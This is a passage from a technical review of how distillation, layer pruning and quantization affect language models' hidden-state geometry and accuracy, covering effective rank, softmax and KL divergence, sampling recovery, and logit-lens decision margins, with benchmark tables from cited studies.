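|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 62.01 | 48.87 | 67% |
| 1,536 | 65.40 | 54.67 | 83% |
| 2,048 | 66.43 | 56.14 | 88% |
| 2,560 | 67.76 | 58.87 | 95% |
| 3,072 | 68.02 | 62.16 | 104% |
| Teacher (3,072) | 66.18 | 60.56 | 100% |

The students' average benchmark score matched the teacher's at about two thirds of the original width, but their MMLU score did so only at a width between 2,560 and 3,072 coordinates. Since the full-width student beat its teacher on both measures, part of each student's score came from the additional training rather than from what it retained. The student with 1,536 coordinates scored 7.5 points lower than the full-width student on MMLU and 2.6 points lower on the average. Broad knowledge therefore seems to depend more on width than the other abilities tested do.

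Chen and colleagues call the result "suggestive rather than a clean isolation". A wider student also has more parameters and does more computation, and they trained only one student at each width. The *UNICOMP* results for Nvidia's two smaller Llamas are consistent with this result. The two models are about equal in size, and the narrower one lost more of its MMLU accuracy than the shallower one.

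Students of equal width can differ greatly in accuracy. In the standard version of Low-Rank Clone, training can change only part of each feedforward matrix. Allowing it to change the whole matrix raised MMLU accuracy from 50.7% to 54.7% in the student of width 1,536. For a student of Qwen2.5 3B, the same change raised it from 36.4% to 50.1% in a closely matched comparison. In each case, the finished models had the same shape and therefore the same rank limit. A low score in a narrow student may therefore reflect poor training as well as limited width.

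### Effective rank

A model may have thousands of coordinates but put most of its variance in a few directions. Effective rank measures how evenly the hidden states use the directions available. To calculate it, researchers centre the hidden states, stack them as rows of a matrix and find the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the states extend along each principal direction. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

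effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18, although the hidden states still vary along four directions. If each direction encodes one feature, a probe can recover all four features in both cases, unless noise drowns out the small ones.

Deleting one of the three small features lowers the effective rank only from 1.18 to 1.12. Shrinking the large feature to match the others raises the effective rank to 4 without adding any information. Effective rank, like CKA, can therefore stay almost the same when a model loses a low-variance feature that it needs.

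The definition of effective rank also varies between studies. Some calculate it from the singular values and others from their squares, which are proportional to the variance along each direction. If the shares of variance are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is 1.18 when calculated from the squares but 2.23 when calculated from the singular values. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition and similar text.

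In *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of reasoning in some narrow students to a collapse in effective rank. They studied a Low-Rank Clone student whose effective rank was far below its teacher's in most layers and whose GSM8K accuracy was 9%. However, Chen and colleagues report two students whose early layers differed in effective rank by a factor of 1.7 but whose nine-test averages were almost identical, at 65.3 and 65.4. This shows that a large difference in effective rank need not affect performance on short-answer tests, but it does not refute the claim about reasoning, because none of the nine tests requires a long written answer.

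### Rank can fall as a model improves

Uncompressed models provide further evidence against treating effective rank as a measure of ability. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank through the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They ran 15,000 texts through each checkpoint and measured the variance of the final hidden state at the last token.

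Effective rank fell sharply at the start of training, rose to two or three times its earlier value, and then fell again. During the rise, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Accuracy on SciQ improved during both the rise and the later fall. Most of the large gain in factual recall, measured by TriviaQA, came during the later fall, as the hidden states concentrated in fewer directions.

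The same study found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the effective rank of a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. After this training, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. The lower effective rank accompanied more reliable but less varied answers, and a single accuracy score would not have shown both changes.

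Li and colleagues also deleted directions from the hidden states. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, and OLMo-2 7B's fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. Random guessing would give 25%. Accuracy changed little when they instead removed the directions with the most variance. The models depended on many directions that contribute little to the total variance.

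Li and colleagues take this as support for measures that use all the directions, such as effective rank, but effective rank barely changes when these particular directions are lost.

They describe their findings as "primarily correlational". During training, the later layers can adapt as the variance concentrates, which they cannot do after pruning alone. A fall in rank after pruning may still be a sign of damage, but it does not by itself establish that the model has lost an ability.

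### When removing layers improves accuracy

Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, report that pruning can reduce the spread of a model's hidden states and still improve the model on some tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a wider spread means more ability. They studied TALE, a pruning method that repeatedly deletes the layer whose removal most improves accuracy on a chosen task, until no deletion helps.

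After fine-tuning on mathematics problems with written solutions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.5% on MATH500, which resembles the training data, and removing layers never improved that score. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, removing five layers raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. Removing layers from a 120-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same kind of data added 7 points on MMLU mathematics and nothing on MATH500.

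Their explanation is that some layers distort the hidden states of unfamiliar inputs. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the hidden state of the last token and those of earlier tokens. From layer 14 onwards, the distances were larger for MMLU than for MATH500. After pruning, the MMLU distances moved towards those for MATH500. On this account, what matters is whether the spread of the hidden states matches what the later layers received in training, not whether it is wide.

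The best correlational evidence comes from a small transformer that learned to predict the values of linear functions from examples. Sharma and colleagues removed each of its 12 layers in turn and measured its error on unfamiliar inputs. They also compared the covariance of the hidden states (how much the states vary in each direction) for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Removing any one of nine layers reduced the error, and only those nine removals brought the two covariances closer together. Their method of estimating covariance did not work properly on the large models, where they had many more dimensions and fewer samples.

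Other parts of the explanation are less convincing. Sharma and colleagues looked for layers that enlarge the hidden states of unfamiliar inputs. Layer 3 enlarged them by a median factor of 8.5 on MMLU questions about religion, compared with 1.2 on mathematics questions. But TALE kept layer 3 and removed layer 25, which enlarged the hidden states for religion questions by a factor of only 1.09.

They also reversed the small-model experiment to rule out pruning helping only by shrinking the hidden states. According to the main text, pruning increased the distances in this case, but according to the figure caption it reduced them, so the result is unclear.

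Answer format may also play a part. Fine-tuning on written solutions could have made the model worse at choosing between lettered options, and removing layers might have partly reversed this. Sharma and colleagues call the MMLU mathematics questions unfamiliar when reporting accuracy but close to the training data when analysing individual layers. The subject is familiar, but the multiple-choice format is one of the clearest differences from MATH500.

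To test causation, Sharma and colleagues left a layer in place and added a linear map after it that approximately undid its effect. For layer 24, the map raised accuracy from 36.0% to 37.5%, compared with 37.8% when they removed the layer. Doing this for all five layers raised accuracy by a total of 3.1 points, less than half of the 7.4 points gained from pruning. Scaling down what one layer adds to the hidden state also improved accuracy by up to 2.2 points, with most of the gain at the smallest scales.

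Both interventions show that the layers' contributions were harmful on these questions. Neither shows which property was harmful, because undoing or weakening a layer changes both the content of the hidden states and the distances between them. A control experiment by Sharma and colleagues is more informative. They applied a random rotation after layer 24, which preserves every distance between the hidden states at that layer, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The right distances are therefore not enough for the model to answer correctly.

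## How small changes in hidden states spoil generated text

A pruned model can often pick the right answer from a list even when it can no longer write that answer itself. He et al. found that pruned Mistral kept most of its MMLU score while its GSM8K score fell to zero. In their explanation, pruning changes the hidden states slightly, and the output head turns this into a similarly slight change in the logits. Softmax then turns that into a large change in the probabilities, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one. Their formulas hold up well, but the claim about softmax depends heavily on how they measured similarity, and the build-up of errors explains only some of the failures.

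### Choosing an answer and writing one

A study by He and colleagues removed either eight attention layers or eight feedforward layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without retraining. It did the same to E5-Mistral, a related model that finds relevant documents by comparing hidden states.

| Test | Dense | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feedforward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
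| Written answers, average of five | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Document retrieval (E5-Mistral) | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |

Guessing would average 40% on these five multiple-choice tests. Without the feedforward layers, the model kept 83% of its above-chance accuracy but less than 4% of its score on written answers, so guessing can't explain the gap between the two. Removing attention layers harmed retrieval more than removing feedforward layers did, but harmed writing much less.

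The factual questions in NQ-Open usually need only a few words to answer, yet the score still fell from 27.9 to 2.0. Errors building up gradually over hundreds of tokens can't explain that drop, although a model that rambles may fail a strict comparison with the expected answer even if it has retained the fact.

The broken text can look very different from one pruned model to the next. In one math problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still correctly answered 72 after losing four attention layers or four feedforward layers. Without eight attention layers it wrote strings of digits and symbols, and without eight feedforward layers it kept repeating "your and your".

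### From hidden states to probabilities

To trace the damage, He and colleagues ran the dense Qwen model on a text, replaced only one layer with its pruned version, and compared that layer's output with the original. They applied the output head to both vectors to compare the logits, then applied softmax to the logits to compare the probabilities. They repeated this for each layer and each generated token.

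Their formula for hidden states follows from simple geometry. Let h be the original hidden state and Δh the change. One part of Δh points along h and only changes its length. The other part, Δh⊥, is at right angles to h and turns it. If the change is small, the angle of the turn (in radians) is about ‖Δh⊥‖ / ‖h‖. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so

1 − cos(h, h + Δh) ≈ ‖Δh⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²)

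If h has length 100 and the sideways change has length 10, the cosine falls by only 0.005, because the drop is about half the square of the relative change. The same formula holds for logits, where He and colleagues found that the sideways change was even smaller relative to the whole vector.

The paper compares the original probabilities p with the new probabilities q using the KL divergence. Here Δz_i is the change in token i's logit, and T is the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax.

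1. Adding Δz_i to a logit multiplies that token's share by exp(Δz_i/T). Rescaling the shares to add up to 1 gives q_i = p_i × exp(Δz_i/T) / M, where M is the average of exp(Δz/T) over all tokens, weighted by p.
2. It follows that log(p_i/q_i) = log M − Δz_i/T.
3. The KL divergence is the average of this over all tokens, again weighted by p, so it equals log M minus the average of Δz/T.
4. For small changes, log M is approximately the average of Δz/T plus half its variance. The two averages cancel.

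This leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var_p(Δz) / (2T²)

where Var_p is the variance weighted by the original probabilities. For example, if the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1.8, 1.2 and 0 at temperature 1, the formula gives 0.0147, close to the exact value of 0.0154. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. A token with almost no probability has almost no effect on the variance unless its logit changes enormously. A similar formula for the cosine between p and q weights tokens by p², so it depends even more on the likeliest ones.

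Both formulas closely matched the measured values. Hidden states and logits stayed very similar at most depths, except at the first and last layers, while the probabilities often changed a lot.

These layer-by-layer results describe a milder form of damage than the benchmark scores do.

| Measurement | Model | Layers removed | Text the two versions process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at each layer, and checks of the formulas | Qwen2.5-7B | One at a time | The same |
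| Similarity as the answer grows | Qwen2.5-7B | Eight attention layers together | Each its own |
| Probabilities of option letters | Qwen2.5-7B | Eight attention layers together | The same |
| Fall in written answers to 0.8 | Mistral-7B | Eight feedforward layers together | Each its own |

When pruning removes a whole layer, the hidden state passes through unchanged. Comparing the hidden states with and without that layer then gives the cosine between the layer's input and output, which Men and colleagues use to decide which layers to remove. High cosines confirm that most layers barely change the hidden state's direction, but they don't show what happens when eight layers are missing. The probabilities computed from a middle layer's hidden state are also not the model's predictions, because the later layers have yet to act on that state.

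### Whether softmax amplifies the damage

Suppose a model has only two tokens in its vocabulary, and pruning changes their logits from (20, 19) to (19, 20).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the two pairs of logits | 0.9987 |
| The same cosine after subtracting the mean | −1 |
| Probability of the first token | 73% before, 27% after |
| Cosine between the probabilities | 0.65 |
| KL divergence | 0.46 |

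The two tokens must have switched order before the softmax, because the second token already has the higher logit and softmax never changes the order. The change looks like amplification because, by the first measure, the logits have hardly changed while the probabilities have changed a lot.

The cosine is high because the two logits have a large mean, 19.5, both before and after pruning. Subtracting that mean gives (0.5, −0.5) before pruning and (−0.5, 0.5) after it. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the cosine to −1, the lowest possible value. Adding 1,000 to every logit instead would raise the cosine to 0.9999995, also without changing the probabilities.

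Softmax makes the change smaller in Euclidean distance, from 1.41 in the logits to 0.65 in the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities can never move more than half as far as the logits.

Much of the apparent amplification comes from the scale of the measurements. The cosine formula divides the squared change in the logits by their squared length, while the formulas for probabilities use the change undivided. If logits are typically about 10 in size and pruning shifts each one by a random amount, the deviation in the probabilities can be up to about 100 times the deviation in the logits, because only the logit deviation is divided by 10².

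The logits of real models can also share an offset. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that the mean logit equals the dot product of the hidden state with the average row of the output head. Training tends to push all the rows in a common direction, so the mean logit can be far from zero. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the offset without changing the model's predictions. If a company reveals only log-probabilities, researchers can centre those instead, which gives the same result as centring the logits (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025).

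A shared component can also inflate the cosine between hidden states. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between the centres of clusters of hidden states in Pythia-160m was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after centring. However, later layers might use the shared component of hidden states, so the case for discarding it is weaker.

In a model with a realistic vocabulary, the cosine can stay close to 1 when the model's choice of token changes, even if the logits are centred. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 100,000 other tokens, whose logits average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Swapping the logits of the top two tokens still reverses the model's choice, and the KL divergence is still about 0.46, but the cosine between the centred logits is now 0.9999975. The cosine is this high because it gives every token equal weight, including the 100,000 that the model would almost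 never choose.

Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, found the same problem in a real model, using quantization instead of pruning. They reduced the output head of Phi-4-mini to 4 bits per weight and left the model's hidden states unchanged. The squared error in the logits was only 0.24% of their squared size, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.999, but the KL divergence was 1.22. About 93% of the squared error was on tokens with a probability below one in a million.

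Kadav and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the average row from the output head before quantizing it. This tripled the squared error in the logits to 0.71%, but the KL divergence fell to 0.35, meaning the model's predictions were closer to the original model's. The formula He and colleagues derived, half the probability-weighted variance, gave 1.27 without the subtraction and 0.35 with it.

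A logit cosine near 1 is weak evidence that pruning left the logits intact. He and colleagues' similarity scores for logits are uncentred and weight every token equally, so it is still unknown how much of the robustness they report comes from the metric. Repeating the comparison with centred logits, weighted by the dense model's probabilities, would help show this. Their formula suggests that the new comparison would reveal larger changes wherever they found a large KL divergence, because such a divergence requires some likely tokens' logits to move much more than others.

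Their explanation still works with this correction. A hidden state can keep almost the same direction while the gap between the top two logits changes enough to alter the next word. The softmax only converts this change in the logits into a change in the probabilities.

### From one token to the next

Once a model starts writing, attention carries errors forward from the tokens it has already produced. An attention head's output is a weighted sum Σ α_i v_i, where v_i is the vector it takes from token i and α_i is the weight it gives that token. For small errors, pruning changes the sum by about

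Σ α_i Δv_i + Σ Δα_i v_i

The first term comes from changes in the vectors and the second from changes in the attention weights. Errors from the prompt stay fixed once the model has read it, but every generated token can add new ones. A different token also changes the text that the model continues from.

Even a low error rate can ruin a long answer. If a model picks each token correctly 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the answer, it will get a 200-token answer right only 13% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic because real models can sometimes correct a mistake or phrase an answer differently.

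He and colleagues compared the dense Qwen model with the version missing eight attention layers as both solved the problem about Natalia's clips. The two were most similar at the first token, and the difference between them rose sharply afterwards. Part of this rise would have happened without any damage, because the models can word their answers differently. If one begins with "Natalia sold" and the other with "In April", their hidden states at the same position represent different words, even if both reach the right answer. Similarly, He and colleagues found that a quantized model's KL divergence jumped mainly because the model had already answered the question and was producing redundant text. Making both models process the same text would separate the direct effects of pruning from the effects of different wording.

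*ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites better evidence from Men and colleagues, who had a layer-pruned model read the prompt and the full model process only the generated tokens. This restored much of the lost quality, so much of the harm must arise during generation. The experiment doesn't show how much of that harm builds up from earlier tokens and how much the missing layers cause directly at each token.

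A pruned model can also fail at the first token. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models problems like (7 + 5) − 6, with a single digit as the answer, and checked which digit had the highest probability. After they removed a quarter of the layers, average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29% (guessing would give 10%). Fine-tuning on answers from the dense model raised it only to 51.1%. The models wrote nothing before the answer, so errors could not have built up during generation.

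Long answers do not always fail. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, scores on the summarisation test XSum mostly held up, while scores on GSM8K and programming problems fell sharply for certain layers. Models pruned near some of these layers still wrote fluent text. One set out a word problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Conversely, removing layer 24 from Mistral made its text much more repetitive without a matching drop in task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before rambling.

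Errors that build up during generation can make a damaged ability look worse on long answers, but pruning also harms arithmetic directly. A geometric explanation has to account for both the error at the first token and its spread to later tokens.

### Why option letters hold up

In a multiple-choice test, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D without having the model generate text. At temperature 1, the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's is z_A − z_B, the difference between their logits, because the softmax divides both by the same total. The model still chooses correctly as long as the right letter's logit stays above the other three, even if the logits of other tokens change.

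In the Qwen model without eight attention layers, He et al. found that the probabilities of the top tokens changed considerably. The log-probabilities of the option letters kept a similar pattern, and the same letter often remained the most likely option. The letters were usually not among the model's most likely next tokens, and they attribute the letters' stability to this position in the tail of the distribution, where probabilities shift less.

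The low probabilities of the four answer letters can't fully explain why multiple-choice answers survive small changes in the hidden state. Small probabilities change little in absolute terms, but the choice depends on their ratios, which can change just as much in the tail as at the top. The similarity of the letters' rows in the output head may matter more. A change Δh in the hidden state changes the lead of A's logit over B's by (w_A − w_B) · Δh, which is small if the rows are similar, so all four logits would rise or fall by about the same amount. Comparing these rows with those of the model's most likely tokens would test this idea.

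The prompts may also have affected the result. One asked which planet is known as the Red Planet and ended with the list of options. Prompts that end with "Answer:" usually make an option letter the most likely next token, and the letters would then no longer be in the tail of the distribution.

### Answers that slip a few places

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues tracked individual questions to find out whether pruning removes the right answer or only makes the model rank it lower. They pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and tested it on TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages. Each prompt included a passage, and the model had to answer in a few words. They counted an answer as right if it contained the expected wording. They also checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher likelihood than three wrong ones.

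For 28% of the questions that the dense model got right in both formats, the pruned model still chose the right answer from the options but failed to write it. In this 28%, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936 tokens, compared with 17 for questions that the dense model had already failed.

On 900 questions, pruning lowered accuracy under greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%, so the pruned model could still generate most of the right answers it no longer gave under greedy decoding.

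One reason for caution is that the passage was in the prompt, so the test measures a model's ability to find an answer in a text more than the knowledge stored in its weights. A sample can also be correct because the model copied a plausible name or date from the passage. If pruning spreads probability over more tokens, ten samples will cover a wider range of answers even if the model is no better at identifying the right one.

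The scoring may have added to the apparent loss too. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the dense model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The pruned model's answer counts as wrong, although it is only less precise. The first token of the expected answer ranked third, but a high rank for a word like "Around" is weak evidence that the model retained the year.

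Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points in English but by far more in other languages. The table shows the losses for four of them, with and without one solved example in the prompt.

| Language | Share of answers still chosen but no longer written | Points lost, no example | Points lost, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 | 3.5 |
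| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 | 7.5 |

One example in the prompt removed most of the loss in Swahili, Arabic and Russian but helped much less in Bengali. The example may have worked partly by showing the model what form the answer should take. Sampling ten answers recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures under greedy decoding in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali had the largest share of answers that the model could still choose, yet sampling rarely produced them. Wen and colleagues suggest that more of the loss may be genuine in languages that the tokenizer handles poorly. The model also has more chances to go wrong when an answer is split into many tokens, even if the first token ranks near the top.

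Calibrating on text from all nine languages instead of only English improved both written and multiple-choice answers, but the gap between them stayed almost the same, at about 44 points.

In smaller Qwen3 models, pruning reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions at least as much as on written answers. Only the 8B and 14B models clearly kept the ability to choose correct answers while losing the ability to write them. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models may store the relevant information more redundantly. But size can't be the only factor, because Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern and is smaller than Qwen3-8B. Of the questions it had answered correctly in both formats before pruning, there were 50% for which it could still choose the right answer but no longer write it.

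### How far sampling can recover longer answers

Zhang and colleagues removed four of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and repeated the sampling test on longer answers. The pruned model solved 49.0% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt. With 64 attempts, it solved 91.2% at least once, while the dense model solved 88.1% with a single greedy answer. On the programming test HumanEval, 64 attempts raised the pruned model's score only from 2.7% to 20.1%, far below the dense model's 75.0%.

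Comparing 64 attempts with one favors the pruned model. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) gave the pruned and dense models the same number of attempts, up to 2,048 on mathematics problems and 512 on programming problems. They pruned four standard models and three mixture-of-experts models, whose feedforward blocks are divided into many smaller networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. The table shows how many problems the pruned versions of two mixture-of-experts models solved at least once, relative to the dense model and averaged over four tests.

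| What Song and Zheng removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Half the feedforward width | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Half the layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

After losing half its experts, GLM kept only 75.8% of its single-attempt accuracy but could still solve as many problems as before with enough attempts. When layers were removed instead, the right answers mostly disappeared from the samples. The comparison favours removing experts, because that leaves the number of parameters used for each token about the same.

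A model given thousands of attempts at a problem may solve it by luck. Answers to the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 random guesses would include the correct answer 87% of the time. Programming problems are better evidence that an ability has survived, because the code has to pass tests, which is much harder to do by luck.

A model can also be capable of producing a correct answer but need too much computation to find it. On AIME, Qwen without 80% of its experts needed 1,319 attempts to solve 90% as many problems as the dense model could solve at all. The dense model needed 20 attempts to reach the same level. The pruned model generated about 60 times as much text.

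### What a near miss reveals about hidden states

When the right token ranks third, the final hidden state usually contains information that favours it, and the output head can read that information. The token's logit is too low for greedy decoding to choose it, but the same logit may be high enough to produce the answer in one sample out of ten, so whether the model uses the information is a matter of degree.

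The right answer's rank doesn't show how pruning changed the hidden state, because the lead of one token over another is a single number and a hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 coordinates. Pruning could have weakened the direction that favours the right answer or strengthened one that favours a rival. It could also have moved the hidden state a long way in directions that affect neither token. All of these changes are consistent with the right answer ranking third. Wen and colleagues measured the model's outputs but didn't compare its hidden states before and after pruning.

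Choosing correctly from a list is even weaker evidence about the hidden state from which the model tried to write its answer. Reading the candidates produces new hidden states, and the model can compare each candidate with the passage, so it may select an answer that it could not have produced from the question alone. To find out whether the information was present before the model processed any candidates, researchers would have to examine the hidden state where the written answer begins.

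## At what depth an answer forms, and what removing layers does to it

Researchers can track how an answer forms by converting the hidden state at the answer's position into token scores after every layer. Shi and colleagues used this approach to explain why models keep working after some layers are pruned but suddenly fail when more are removed. In their account, the right option overtakes the others only at a certain depth, and a model collapses when pruning removes the layers leading up to that point. This matches where the collapse happened in two of their three models. But the method can miss answers in earlier layers, and the evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions.

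### The logit lens

A model normally applies its final normalisation and output head only after the last layer. The logit lens applies both to the hidden state h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = W × norm(h_ℓ)

where W is the output head. The model's real logits also include everything that the later layers add to h_ℓ. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting those additions to zero.

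If the lens ranks "is" first at layer 10 and "are" first at layer 20 for "The keys to the cabinet", layer 10 may still encode that "keys" is plural. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first.

The lens also has a calibration problem. Suppose the later layers add the same vector to every hidden state. Training fits the output head to hidden states that include this vector, so when the lens leaves it out, some tokens' scores rise and others' fall by fixed amounts. Belrose and colleagues measured such biases by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the model's own average. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model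 differed from those of the 12-billion-parameter version by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

logits at layer ℓ = W × norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training fits the tuned lens's matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ so that its predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens in a 12-layer model. After the eighth layer, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 17.0% of the time and the tuned lens 24.6%. After the last layer, both did so 39.0% of the time.

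The lenses can also give opposite results in the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the logit lens mostly ranked uncommon tokens first there, while the tuned lens ranked very common ones first. To check whether training had taught the tuned lens to favour common tokens, they retrained it with the token "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight. The retrained lens still often ranked "the" first in the early layers.

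*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that correcting the lens by switching to a tuned lens made little difference to an analysis of yes-or-no questions, but it checked this with only 100 prompts and one training run.

### When the right option takes the lead

Shi and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B as they answered multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they calculated the decision margin, which is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, averaged over N questions:

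DM(ℓ) = (1/N) × Σ (z_correct − max z_wrong)

They also measured option frequency, the share of questions on which each option scored highest. The margin shows whether the right option leads on average, and the frequencies show whether the model favours one option regardless of the question.

In the dense models, the margin was negative in the early layers and rose sharply above zero at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The layers before this transition are called the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. In Llama3-8B, one option dominated the model's choices up to about layer 13. The choices then became more varied, and after layer 18 their frequencies closely matched those of the correct answers.

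A fixed bias in the lens could produce a similar pattern even if the hidden state already favoured the right answer. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. At some layer, the hidden state raises the correct option's logit by s, but the lens always adds b to option A. The margin is s + b when A is correct and s − b otherwise, which gives an average of

s − b/2

With s = 1 and b = 3, the average margin is −0.5 and A scores highest on every question. But subtracting 3 from A's logit would make every answer correct.

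Shi and colleagues apply the model's final normalisation before the output head to make the layers comparable. The ordinary logit lens already includes this step, which does not remove a fixed preference for one option. Subtracting each option's average logit across all questions would remove that preference, provided each option is correct equally often. If the margin still crossed zero at the same layer, the evidence for a transition would be much stronger.

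Averaging can also place the transition at the wrong depth. If the correct option leads by 1 on three questions and trails by 4 on a fourth, the average margin is −0.25, although the model is right 75% of the time. The paper's introduction describes the margin as a gap in probability, but the formula uses logits. The two gaps have the same sign on any single question, but their averages can differ in sign because logit gaps are unbounded and a few large ones can outweigh the rest. The size of the jump therefore also depends on the scale of the logits at each layer.

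### Locating the answer by intervention

Activation patching can help find the layer at which an answer forms without applying the output head to intermediate layers. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave models the same question twice, with the correct answer listed under A in one prompt and under B in the other. They copied the hidden state at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. If the model then answers B, the copied state already contains enough information to determine the choice.

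In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching indicated that the model selects a letter at layer 24, but the lens showed the largest increases in that letter's score at layers 26 and 29. Because the lens showed the choice late, Wiegreffe and colleagues say that negative lens results in earlier layers are uninformative. Likewise, a negative margin in the Silent Phase can't show that the model hasn't yet computed the answer.

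Even a tuned lens can misplace a transition. Gupta and colleagues copied hidden states from a sentiment task, where the options were "positive" and "negative", into a model answering MMLU questions. The model still answered with a letter when the states were patched into early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they were patched into later ones. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change well in three models but not in Llama3-8B, partly because it ranked "neutral" highly, although that was not an option. The decision margin measures a different transition, but much of the evidence from Shi and colleagues also comes from Llama3-8B.

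### Two tokens, two matches

To see how pruning affects the transition, Shi and colleagues repeatedly recalculated Block Influence, the cosine-based score used in ShortGPT, and removed the layer with the lowest score. If accuracy dropped too sharply, they restarted from a model with the same number of layers removed all at once.

Llama3-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge collapsed after half of its layers were removed. Measured by CKA, the pruned model's last layer best matched layer 24 of the original dense model when averaged over the text, but only layer 9 at the decision token, where the model chooses its answer.

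Averaging hidden states across a prompt hides damage at the decision token. In a 100-token prompt, a change to that token's hidden state moves the average by only a hundredth as much. Earlier tokens cannot attend to the decision token, so their hidden states can look much the same whether or not the model goes on to answer correctly.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden representations survive while its "decision representations" do not. But the decision token's vector is also a hidden state, from the same layer of the same model. Their result is better evidence that researchers should measure geometry at the token where the answer forms, since a comparison there detects the collapse that an average over the text misses.

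The match with layer 9 doesn't mean that the pruned model stops working at that depth. It still contains layers 12 to 16 and 29 to 31 of the original, and the best match among the dense model's layers can still be poor. With the 500 questions used in the comparison and 4,096 coordinates, ordinary linear CKA would give two unrelated sets of random vectors a score of about 0.89, so a high score by itself means little here. The difference at the decision token doesn't explain why the model fails either. The model calculates its answer from that hidden state, so almost anything that changes the answer will also change the state.

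On HellaSwag, the deep layers of pruned Llama2-7B remained similar to the dense model's at the decision token, but accuracy was at chance. Shi and colleagues see this as a limitation of similarity scores. However, the dense model also did very badly on that test, with a negative margin at every layer. It had little ability to lose, so CKA, a similarity score, correctly showed that the two models were alike.

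### What layer 17 does

Some of the most useful evidence comes from removing one or two layers near the transition in Llama3-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent for models that were not retrained.

| Test | Options | Without 16 | Without 17 | Without 18 | Without 19 | Without 17 and 18 | Without 18 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 68.5 | 47.4 | 65.0 | 71.9 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
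| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 82.8 | 72.3 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 55.0 | 65.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 92.8 | 84.7 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 68.0 | 80.4 |
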